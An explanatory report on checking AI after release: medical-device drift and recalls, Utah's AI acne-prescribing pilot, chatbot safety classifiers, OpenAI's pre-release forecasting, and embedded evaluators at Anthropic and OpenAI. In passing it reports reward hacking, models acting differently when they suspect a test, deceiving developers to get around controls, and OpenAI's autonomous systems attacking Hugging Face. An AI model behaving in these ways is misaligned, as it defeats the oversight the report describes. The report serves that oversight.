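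### An update to a lung-scan classifier

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses CT scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its first version used only the scan. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. If these are missing, the software uses the first version.

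*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how the maker tested this update under its change plan. Sensitivity had to be significantly above 30%. Specificity, the share of patients without IPF whom the software correctly rules out, had to be significantly above 80%. The test also had to rule out a drop of more than 10 percentage points from the first version on either measure. Both versions analysed scans from the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF.

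| Measure | Floor | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 30% | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 80% | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The update passed, which is good evidence that the second version is not much worse than the first. Both intervals include zero, so the test doesn't show that the second version is better.

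With only 83 IPF patients in the test group, an update had to find at least 33 of them to clear the 30% floor, just one fewer than the first version found (41%). A version that found 32 (39%) would fail, because at the usual 5% significance level its true sensitivity could still be 30%. With a much larger test group, a version with a sensitivity of 35% could clear the same floor, and the 10-point margin would matter more.

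Using the same patients for both versions makes the comparison fair, but those patients entered registries and clinical trials between 2005 and 2018. The result is therefore weak evidence of how either version performs on the scanners hospitals use now. If a maker tried many candidate updates on one group of patients and kept the best, some of the improvement would also be luck.

### How an unchanged model can get worse

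A model can become less accurate even if its maker never changes it. The FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* points out that scanning equipment, procedures and patients differ between hospitals and change over time. A hospital may buy a scanner that produces sharper images than those the model was trained on, or doctors may adopt new criteria for a diagnosis, making some of the model's previously correct answers wrong.

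Both versions of Fibresolve detected only 11.8% of IPF cases in patients whose lungs still worked well. If a hospital began scanning people earlier in the disease, the unchanged software would miss a larger share of cases.

The quickest check is to monitor the inputs. A hospital can compare patients' ages, scanner models and image brightness with those in the data used to test the device. This check doesn't require knowing anyone's true diagnosis, but many of the changes it finds are harmless.

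Hospitals can also monitor the model's outputs with a control chart, which plots a figure over time between limits it would rarely cross by chance. Suppose a hospital processes 1,000 scans a month and the model normally flags 8% of them. The usual limits are three standard deviations either side of the average, which here are about 5.4% and 10.6%. If a new scanner made the model flag 12%, the hospital would probably notice within a month.

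The same chart would be almost useless for detecting missed disease. If 10 of the 1,000 patients are ill and sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, the model flags one fewer patient a month. To detect the drop, the hospital has to find out which unflagged patients later turned out to be ill. Even with perfect follow-up, it would see about 24 missed cases a year instead of 12. A control chart of yearly misses would have an upper limit of about 22, so the drop would trigger an alarm only about 70% of the time. Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, warns that a decline in a model's performance can go unnoticed for months.

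Someone also has to act when an alarm goes off. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Marcus Schabacker, who heads the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, advises hospitals to decide before they introduce a device who has the authority to intervene. In practice, someone must be able to override the device, suspend it across a unit and declare it safe to use again.

### What recalls and incident reports can show

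Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* notes that this route does not require prospective tests on people. Such tests are also rare after release. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials. Three devices had studies of patient outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

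Researchers look for problems in recalls and incident reports. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. They searched for each one in the FDA's database of incident reports and in safety notices from 18 European countries. They found that 43 devices had a recall, half of them within 458 days of authorisation.

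The reports did contain useful warnings. Makers later recalled 21 of the 77 devices that appeared in at least one of the two sources (27%), compared with 22 of the other 826 (2.7%). But because the second group is so large, a verifier who looked only at devices with reports would have missed about half of the 43 recalled devices.

Recalls were also less common among devices with a published clinical study (2.6%) than among those without one (7.8%). This is weak evidence that the studies prevented recalls, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Ren and colleagues adjusted for some of these differences and estimated that devices with missing information about clinical studies had 1.39 times the recall risk of devices with a study. The plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference.

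A recall doesn't always involve the AI. Products that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone, and some of the problems reported for these devices were electrical or mechanical. The most common type of problem, affecting 12 of the 43 recalled devices, concerned how people used the device. Makers may be able to fix some of these problems with better instructions or training, without changing the model.

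Incident reports cannot give an error rate, because they don't record how often people used the device without trouble. Ten reports could come from a thousand scans or a million. People also can't report errors they don't notice. ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Gradual drift is especially unlikely to produce a report, since a doctor who sees one missed tumour can't tell that the model now misses twice as many as it used to.

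### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the checks. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician approves each of the first 100 prescriptions before it takes effect, reviews later decisions, up to the 500th, after the AI makes them, and then checks a weekly sample.

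The short list is probably the best protection against serious harm. It excludes isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects, and ordinary software can enforce the list on every prescription. The reviews are needed for subtler errors, such as a cream that is on the list but wrong for the patient.

If the physician finds no errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the AI's error rate. The table assumes a weekly sample of 20 prescriptions.

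| Reviews without an error | Highest error rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| First 100 | 3% |
| First 500 | 0.6% |
| One weekly sample of 20 | 14% |
| A year of weekly samples (1,040) | 0.3% |

An error rate of 0.6% would mean 60 wrong prescriptions in every 10,000. That may be acceptable for mild creams, but it is 60 times the ceiling in the hospital's contract for dangerous doses. The bound also depends on how the physician counts errors in the first 100. If the AI proposes the wrong cream and the physician corrects it, the physician still has to record an error, even though the patient received the right treatment.

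The physician may also miss errors. Schabacker doubts that a nominal human review, such as a quick glance at an X-ray, offers much protection, because a hospital can't learn from it how often its reviewers catch serious mistakes. If Utah's physician noticed only half of the wrong prescriptions, 500 reviews that found no errors would rule out only error rates above about 1.2%. The pilot could measure how often the physician catches errors by adding some prescriptions with known errors to the reviews.

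After the 500th prescription, rare errors become hard to find. If 1 prescription in 1,000 is wrong, a weekly sample of 20 has a 2% chance of including an error, so the physician would need about a year on average to find the first. An error that affects only pregnant patients could be just as rare in the sample, even if the AI makes it for every one of them. The pilot could reduce this problem by sampling more patients from higher-risk groups.

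The weekly sample is also slow to reveal a sudden change. Suppose an update makes 1 in 50 prescriptions wrong. Each sample would then have a one in three chance of including an error, so it would take about three weeks on average to find the first one. The 500 earlier reviews would be weak evidence about the new version. Utah could agree in advance which changes are allowed, as the FDA does, and require a physician to review every prescription again for a while after each update.

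Some errors won't show up in any sample of prescriptions. If a patient forgets to mention an allergy, a physician who reads the same record will probably agree with the AI. A skin reaction may begin only after the review, so the pilot would also need to follow up with patients.

### Surveillance after release

In September 2025 the FDA asked for ideas on measuring how AI devices perform in real use, including how to detect changes over time, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The American Hospital Association replied that oversight should focus on riskier devices and address hospitals' limited resources, as 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight* reported. A small hospital, for example, may have no one to maintain a control chart for every device.

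On 3 December 2026 ECRI (2026) announced that it had won an FDA contract to monitor the real-world performance of AI devices. Schabacker had said in November that ECRI was looking for US hospitals to help build a way of measuring devices over time. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, a physician's blog post (Yesil, 2026), describes the project's advisory group of hospitals, analysis of 12 months of data from devices in use, and public dashboards. Recruitment of hospitals runs until March 2027, so if the 12 months start after that, full results won't be available until spring 2028.

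Pooling data from many hospitals should help with the shortage of confirmed cases. The hospital with 10 ill patients a month needed a year of follow-up for a 70% chance of noticing that its model was missing twice as many of them. Twelve such hospitals using the same model would collect as many cases in a month as one collects in a year. However, the average could hide a problem at one hospital with an unusual scanner.

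Under another contract, the FDA awarded Cognita Imaging $1.29 million to develop a "jury" of language models that evaluates AI-written radiology reports for errors (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). The project covers 1 million exams, far more than radiologists could easily reread. But if the models on the jury were trained on similar data, they may overlook the same mistakes, much as evaluators who shared one belief about Infineon's chips could all have skipped the same test.

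Harvey writes that the UK and the EU, like the United States, spent 2026 shifting more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use. Makers face conditional authorisation and duties to monitor their products, which Harvey thinks will help patients only if someone funds and enforces the monitoring. Yesil's site also reports draft UK guidance that would limit five AI tools for prostate cancer imaging to a two-year trial period instead of full adoption.

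EU law already requires makers to issue safety notices when they correct a device in use, but the notices are scattered across national regulators' websites. Ren and colleagues used software to collect notices from 18 countries and found 909 that matched AI devices in their study. After they removed duplicates and notices about accessories and other unrelated matters, 179 remained, covering 39 of the 903 devices.

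## General-purpose AI services: live conduct and outside inspectors

A company that runs a general-purpose chatbot can search users' conversations for forbidden answers, whereas a hospital may not learn how many cancers its scanning software missed until doctors diagnose them later. The chatbot's customers and regulators can't see other people's conversations, so they depend on the company's figures or on inspectors the company lets in.

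### Searching live conversations

Providers search live traffic with classifiers, which are usually small, fast models that score each conversation for one kind of violation, such as instructions for making a weapon. The provider can then block the answer or send the conversation to a reviewer. A classifier can stop covering some traffic without anyone noticing. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap it had previously missed, and revised its rating of a related chemical and biological risk.

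A provider could notice such a gap much sooner by sending a few known violations through each part of its service every day. If the classifier normally catches 90% of them, it would miss five in a row only about once in 100,000 tries, so five straight misses would almost certainly mean that something had broken.

Grouped summaries can reveal problems that nobody built a classifier to find. In Clio, a system that Anthropic described in 2024, a model summarises each conversation without personal details, software groups similar summaries, and a model labels each group. Analysts see only the groups, and the system leaves out very small ones because they might identify someone. With a tool like this, the hospital's provider might notice that patients had begun using a service meant for pharmacists. But an analyst would probably never see a violation that happened once in a million conversations,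 because its group would be too small.

### One violation in a million conversations

Suppose a chatbot gives instructions for making a nerve agent in one conversation in a million. Suppose also that a classifier catches every such conversation but wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. A million conversations would then produce one correct flag and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 0.1% of flags would be correct. With the same classifier, that percentage would be higher if violations were more common.

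| True rate of violations | Real flags per million conversations | False flags per million conversations | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 999 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The hospital's ceiling for wrong doses is in the second row. Even if its provider were exactly at that ceiling, ten of every eleven flags would be false.

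The provider can't solve this by subtracting the number of false flags it expects. If a new television series about poisoners raised the number of false flags from 1,000 to 1,010 per million conversations, the ten extra flags would be ten times as many as real violations produce.

Someone therefore has to read the flagged conversations. At two minutes per conversation, a reviewer would spend about 33 hours finding one violation. A service with 100 million conversations a day would need more than 400 reviewers working eight hours each. A slower, more accurate model could read the flagged conversations first. If it dismissed 98% of the false flags, reviewers would see about 20 false flags for each real violation. It would dismiss fewer if both models wrongly flagged the same harmless conversations, such as a toxicology student's questions.

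Reviewers make mistakes too. If a reviewer wrongly confirms 1% of the 1,000 false flags, the provider will record ten false violations for each real one. A second, independent reviewer with the same error rate could cut the ten to about 0.1. However, if each reviewer also misses 10% of real violations, both will confirm only 81% of them.

The number of confirmed violations is a minimum, because reading flagged conversations does not show how many violations the classifier missed. If it missed half of them, a reviewer would have to read about 6 million unflagged conversations to have a 95% chance of finding one. Planting known violations takes less work and gives an estimate of the share missed, but only for the kinds of violation the provider thought to plant.

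That minimum can still be useful to a large provider. A provider with 100 million conversations a day would confirm about 50 violations a day if its classifier caught half of them, and would notice a doubling almost at once. At the same rate of violations, a hospital with 5,000 conversations a day would have fewer than two a year.

### Running a new model on past conversations

Live monitoring finds violations only after they have happened. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tried to estimate their rate before release. The team took real conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message and had the new model write the next answer. A third model then graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and deceiving the user about tool use.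 After the release, the team used the same grader on real traffic to compare the forecast with what happened.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the team finalized its forecasts before looking at the real rates, although the software included an update made after the release. The team made its forecasts for earlier models in hindsight, so they are weaker evidence.

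When the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. In the categories that OpenAI also tests with prompts chosen to provoke misbehaviour, the forecasts were right 92% of the time, while predictions based on those prompts were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. Most forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

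The assumption that nothing would change was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was in 11 of the 20 categories. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, but in only three of the nine where it didn't. Because a provider can't know beforehand which categories will change, a forecast close to the current rate adds little, but one that differs greatly is a good reason to investigate before release.

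The worst error was in forecasting "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its training is scored. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If a contract had set a limit of 10 per 100,000, the forecast would have been within it, but the released model would have exceeded it more than three times over. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live service. They estimate that a perfect simulation would have reduced the worst error to a factor of about 2.5.

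The hospital could allow for forecasts that are up to five times too low by requiring a forecast below 1 in 50,000 to protect its ceiling of 1 in 10,000. It would then need about 150,000 clean answers to support the forecast, instead of 30,000. If the forecast were 21 times too low, the actual rate would still exceed the ceiling.

OpenAI's figures would not represent the hospital's use, because the study left out business customers, software that calls the models directly, and conversations with attached files. The hospital's laboratory could instead run each new version on the pharmacists' past questions.

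Evaluators outside OpenAI can use the same method with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Forecasts from WildChat were less accurate than those from OpenAI's own data but still informative.

Conduct also varied while one model was in service, in many categories by more than it changed from one release to the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of this. A provider that measured conduct only around release dates could miss these changes.

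### Models that recognise a test

A model may infer from a question that it is being tested and answer more carefully than usual. Suppose the hospital's model recognises 90% of the laboratory's 30,000 questions as tests and never recommends a wrong dose in those answers. Only the other 3,000 answers are evidence about ordinary use. If none of them recommends a wrong dose either, the rule of three rules out a violation rate above 1 in 1,000, not the 1 in 10,000 it would give for all 30,000. The laboratory usually doesn't know what share the model recognised, so it can't correct the figure.

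Telling the model that the conversation is real doesn't solve the problem. In an experiment in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), the system prompt told models that they were in real use, but they still estimated a 15% to 55% probability that they were being evaluated. With no system prompt, their estimates were about as high or higher.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave equally well in real use if it is equally suspicious there, so the laboratory needs to know whether its tests arouse more suspicion than real conversations do. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) measures this by comparing tests with records of UK AI Security Institute staff using Claude Code for their own work. The study separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by an artificial setting, such as unrealistic replies from tools. If the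 test tasks resemble the real ones, suspicion caused by the task should appear in both and do little to weaken the evidence, whereas suspicion caused by an artificial setting appears only in the test.

Tests that rerun past conversations are harder for a model to recognize because real users wrote the prompts. Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test about as often in rerun conversations as in live traffic, and much more often in traditional evaluations.

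Comparisons of this kind can go wrong when different companies' models wrote the conversations. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked models how likely a transcript was to be a test, and their answers depended partly on which company's model had written it. The difference between Claude transcripts and GPT or Gemini transcripts remained even after the judging model had rewritten parts of the last nine messages. The paper recommends using real conversations written by the same family of models as the judge. OpenAI's study did something similar by running each GPT-5 model on conversations with another GPT-5 model.

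In UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### Inspectors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside testers have usually received a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, objects to this practice in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model can do serious harm inside the company long before its release, and some risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment. An outsider who only questions the model may never learn that a classifier has been off for months.

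One alternative is to inspect companies periodically instead of at each release. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, describes a pilot of this approach at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside the four companies and had access to their most capable internal models.

Anthropic went further on 15 October 2026, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had begun giving METR staff "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), their access to internal tools and systems is nearly the same as that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic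 can require them to remove some sensitive information, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company cannot veto publication.

Earlier work did not include the right to publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a METR review published on 20 October, was agreed under those earlier terms. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked any of it but did neither.

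A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisations to delay publication. The table compares their assignments with METR's at Anthropic.

| Inspectors | What they examine | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and practices | Six people, with nearly the same tools as the company's risk team | No veto; Anthropic can require some redactions |
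| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; what employees say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Researchers using Goodfire's own analysis software | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, but also publishes findings |
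| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Versions of the model, training records and monitoring records | OpenAI's general terms |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models, at least one of them internal | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, after the company's autonomous systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agreements grant much narrower access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant requests for more access.

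In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx pointed out that no inspector can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. That could discourage employees from reporting problems in confidence. OpenAI replied that inspectors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

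The inspectors have some protection against interference. According to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can't demand redactions from Apollo merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work essential to the pilot. Transluce will publish a list of its access requests and OpenAI's decisions on them, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce found a serious fault in a model used only inside OpenAI, it would tell the committee but could not tell the public.

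Neither company has given inspectors any power over it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic and that the company could withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff also have close social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, and the lack of a veto answers part of the criticism. But an inspector who depends on the company for access still has a reason not to offend it, as does a laboratory hired by a manufacturer to certify its product. Neither METR at Anthropic nor Transluce at OpenAI accepts payment for the work, which removes one source of pressure.

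### What METR found at Anthropic

Reviewers with non-public information had already found faults in Anthropic's reports. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model, and its summary counted one missing response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of other evidence, but thought the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

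The next dispute concerned a limit that Anthropic had set for itself, a threshold in its safety policy for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment.

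Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, though a true figure above two was still plausible. Brinsa adds that METR used the private version's numbers to calculate a factor of 1.97 for one leading indicator.

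With this much uncertainty, an estimate of 1.97 cannot show whether the true value is above or below 2, so the public wording understated how close Anthropic might be to its threshold. A reader with only the public version could not have compared the two wordings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

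METR also made its own estimate, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. The team concluded that the models' abilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

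The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3. The benchmark analysis gave 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analytical choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its threshold, but Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company had already met it.

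Readers cannot repeat most of this analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, which is plausible for details of how it trains its models. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They still have to trust METR's judgement of the redacted evidence, much of which METR writes had several plausible interpretations.

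A second inspector with the same access could repeat the work and disagree in public. Anthropic could also publish a cryptographic commitment to the redacted data, so that a regulator who gained access later could confirm that METR had seen the same data.

An inspector of this kind, working inside the provider, could help the hospital by comparing the reported rate of wrong doses with the internal records, checking whether the classifier had run all year, and reading a random sample of its flags. The assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI, however, concentrate on severe risks and the companies' safety work, not on promises to individual customers.

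### Legal duties after release

Embedded inspection is voluntary. Anthropic and other companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the pledge is not legally binding. The main binding duties for general-purpose AI are in the EU's AI Act and US state laws.

| Law | Who must comply | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Start date |
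|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of the most capable models, normally those trained with more than 10^25 operations | "Without undue delay" | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of systems for uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
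| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

The EU rules for models with systemic risk require providers to evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, and record and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

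A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lets providers show that they meet these duties. It sets deadlines for a first incident report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Signatories also agree to monitor their models after release and to give independent evaluators free access for that purpose. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

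The high-risk rules will require more routine monitoring. Providers will have to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on a system's performance throughout its life. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone these duties, so a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, does not yet have to meet them.

California's law covers a short list of critical incidents. One is a model deceiving its developer outside of testing to get around controls, when the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. Each violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million.

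The hospital could not learn from any of these incident rules whether its provider had kept wrong doses within the agreed limit. If a pharmacist spotted a dangerous recommendation and rejected it, nobody would be harmed and the provider would normally have nothing to report. The rate of wrong doses could therefore rise to ten times the limit without a reportable incident, so the hospital still needs its own contract to define a violation, require violations to be counted and give it the right to inspect.

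## What repeated breaks and repairs do to a guarantee

The hospital's contract also has to cover what happens after someone breaks one of its protections. Researchers have broken secure enclaves, certified chips and AI filters many times, and the makers have repaired some of them. Ten breaks and ten repairs could be a reason to trust a protection more, because every product has a limited number of flaws and ten of them are gone, or to trust it less, because people rarely find ten flaws in a product that has only a few. To judge which is right, we also need some measure of how much work each break took.

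### Why common flaws disappear first

Some flaws cause trouble within minutes, while others need a rare combination of circumstances. *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) works out how this difference affects a large program that people test at random, repairing each flaw as they find it.

A flaw that makes a fraction E of tests fail has a probability of about e^(−Et) of remaining undetected after t tests, so on average it adds E × e^(−Et) to the program's failure rate. This is small for a common flaw, because testers have almost certainly removed it, and for a very rare flaw, because it hardly ever causes a failure. The largest contribution, about 0.37/t, comes from flaws with E = 1/t, which testers are just beginning to find. In a program with many flaws of differing rarity, the total failure rate falls roughly as k/t, where k depends on the program's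 initial quality and how much of it the tests cover.

Suppose a program has 60 flaws. Ten of them each cause a failure about once every 10 hours, another ten each cause one about once every 100 hours, and so on, up to the last ten, which each cause one about once every million hours.

| Hours of testing | Flaws left | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53 | 2 hours |
| 100 | 43 | 21 hours |
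| 1,000 | 33 | 210 hours |
| 10,000 | 23 | 2,100 hours |

In this example, ten times as much testing removes only ten more flaws but makes failures about ten times rarer. Repairs therefore help, although many flaws remain. Each new flaw takes about 26% more work to find than the one before. If the tenth break of a protection took no more work than the first, the repairs have not made the protection noticeably stronger.

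This kind of progress is slow. Brady and colleagues note that a program needs at least 10,000 hours of testing before it can run for 10,000 hours between failures. The improvement also applies mainly to the kinds of use the testers tried. In their experience, when one team has almost stopped finding flaws, a new tester often quickly finds several important ones.

The theory also assumes that repairs work and add no new flaws. Providers of AI services often replace their models, and each new model may bring flaws that nobody has tested for. Finding a flaw in a chip doesn't remove it if the owner can't update the chip. For example, the older YubiKeys affected by the EUCLEAK flaw remain vulnerable.

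### A defender with 10,000 times the attacker's resources

A defender has to find every flaw, because an attacker may need only one. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* illustrates this with a program that has a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average, so testing turns up about one flaw per 1,000 hours. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one flaw, while a defender who tests for 10 million hours a year finds about 10,000 of the million.

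Those 10,000 are only 1% of the flaws, so there is about a 1% chance that the defender has found the attacker's flaw. (Anderson printed 100,000 flaws and 10%, but his inputs give 10,000 and 1%, which strengthen his argument.) After ten years, the attacker has found about ten flaws, and the chance that the defender has found any particular one is still less than 10%. The defender would need about 69 years for an even chance of finding the attacker's first flaw.

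If only 1% of the flaws affect security, the attacker needs 100,000 hours to find a useful one, but the chance that the defender has already found it is still 1%.

The defender does much better when the protection depends on a small component. Suppose the component has ten flaws that each take a million hours to find on average. In one year, the defender would almost certainly find all ten, and the attacker would have about a 1% chance of finding any. This favours simple parts, such as a short program that blocks doses outside the approved range. Anderson also points out that one repair can sometimes remove a whole class of flaws.

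### Whether OpenBSD became more secure

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter looked for evidence that repairs reduce the number of flaws left in a real program. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. If flaws did not become harder to find there, they probably would not in less careful projects either.

"Milk or Wine: Does Software Security Improve with Age?" examines 140 vulnerabilities reported in OpenBSD from May 1998 to November 2005, a period covering 15 versions. It traces each one through old source code to find when developers introduced and repaired it. The first of the 15 versions already contained 87 of the vulnerabilities, or 62%. That share is unsurprising because 61% of the code in the last version had not changed since the first.

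The old flaws did become rarer, with 58 reported in the first half of the study and 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models, and only one fitted the dates acceptably. In that model, the rate of discovery eventually falls in inverse proportion to time, much as Brady's theory predicts. The estimated rate fell from about one old flaw every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end. They also estimated from the model that people had reported about two-thirds of the old flaws, leaving about 40.

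Half of the reported old flaws lasted at least 2.6 years after the study began. A verifier who learns of a break therefore can't assume that the protection worked until then.

The study's main weakness is that nobody recorded how many people were searching or how skilled they were. Reports would also have halved if half of the searchers had lost interest. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla's code rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. A count of repairs may therefore partly measure how many people are working on them.

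Results for other programs were mixed. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* could not rule out that vulnerabilities were being found at a constant rate, and Ozment and Schechter report that he found no convincing decline for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 or FreeBSD 4.0. Later, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of data on Firefox. Both programs became less vulnerable over time, though newer code was not necessarily more secure. The optimist seems right that well-maintained software becomes more secure, but the improvement takes years.

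### The record of AI safeguards

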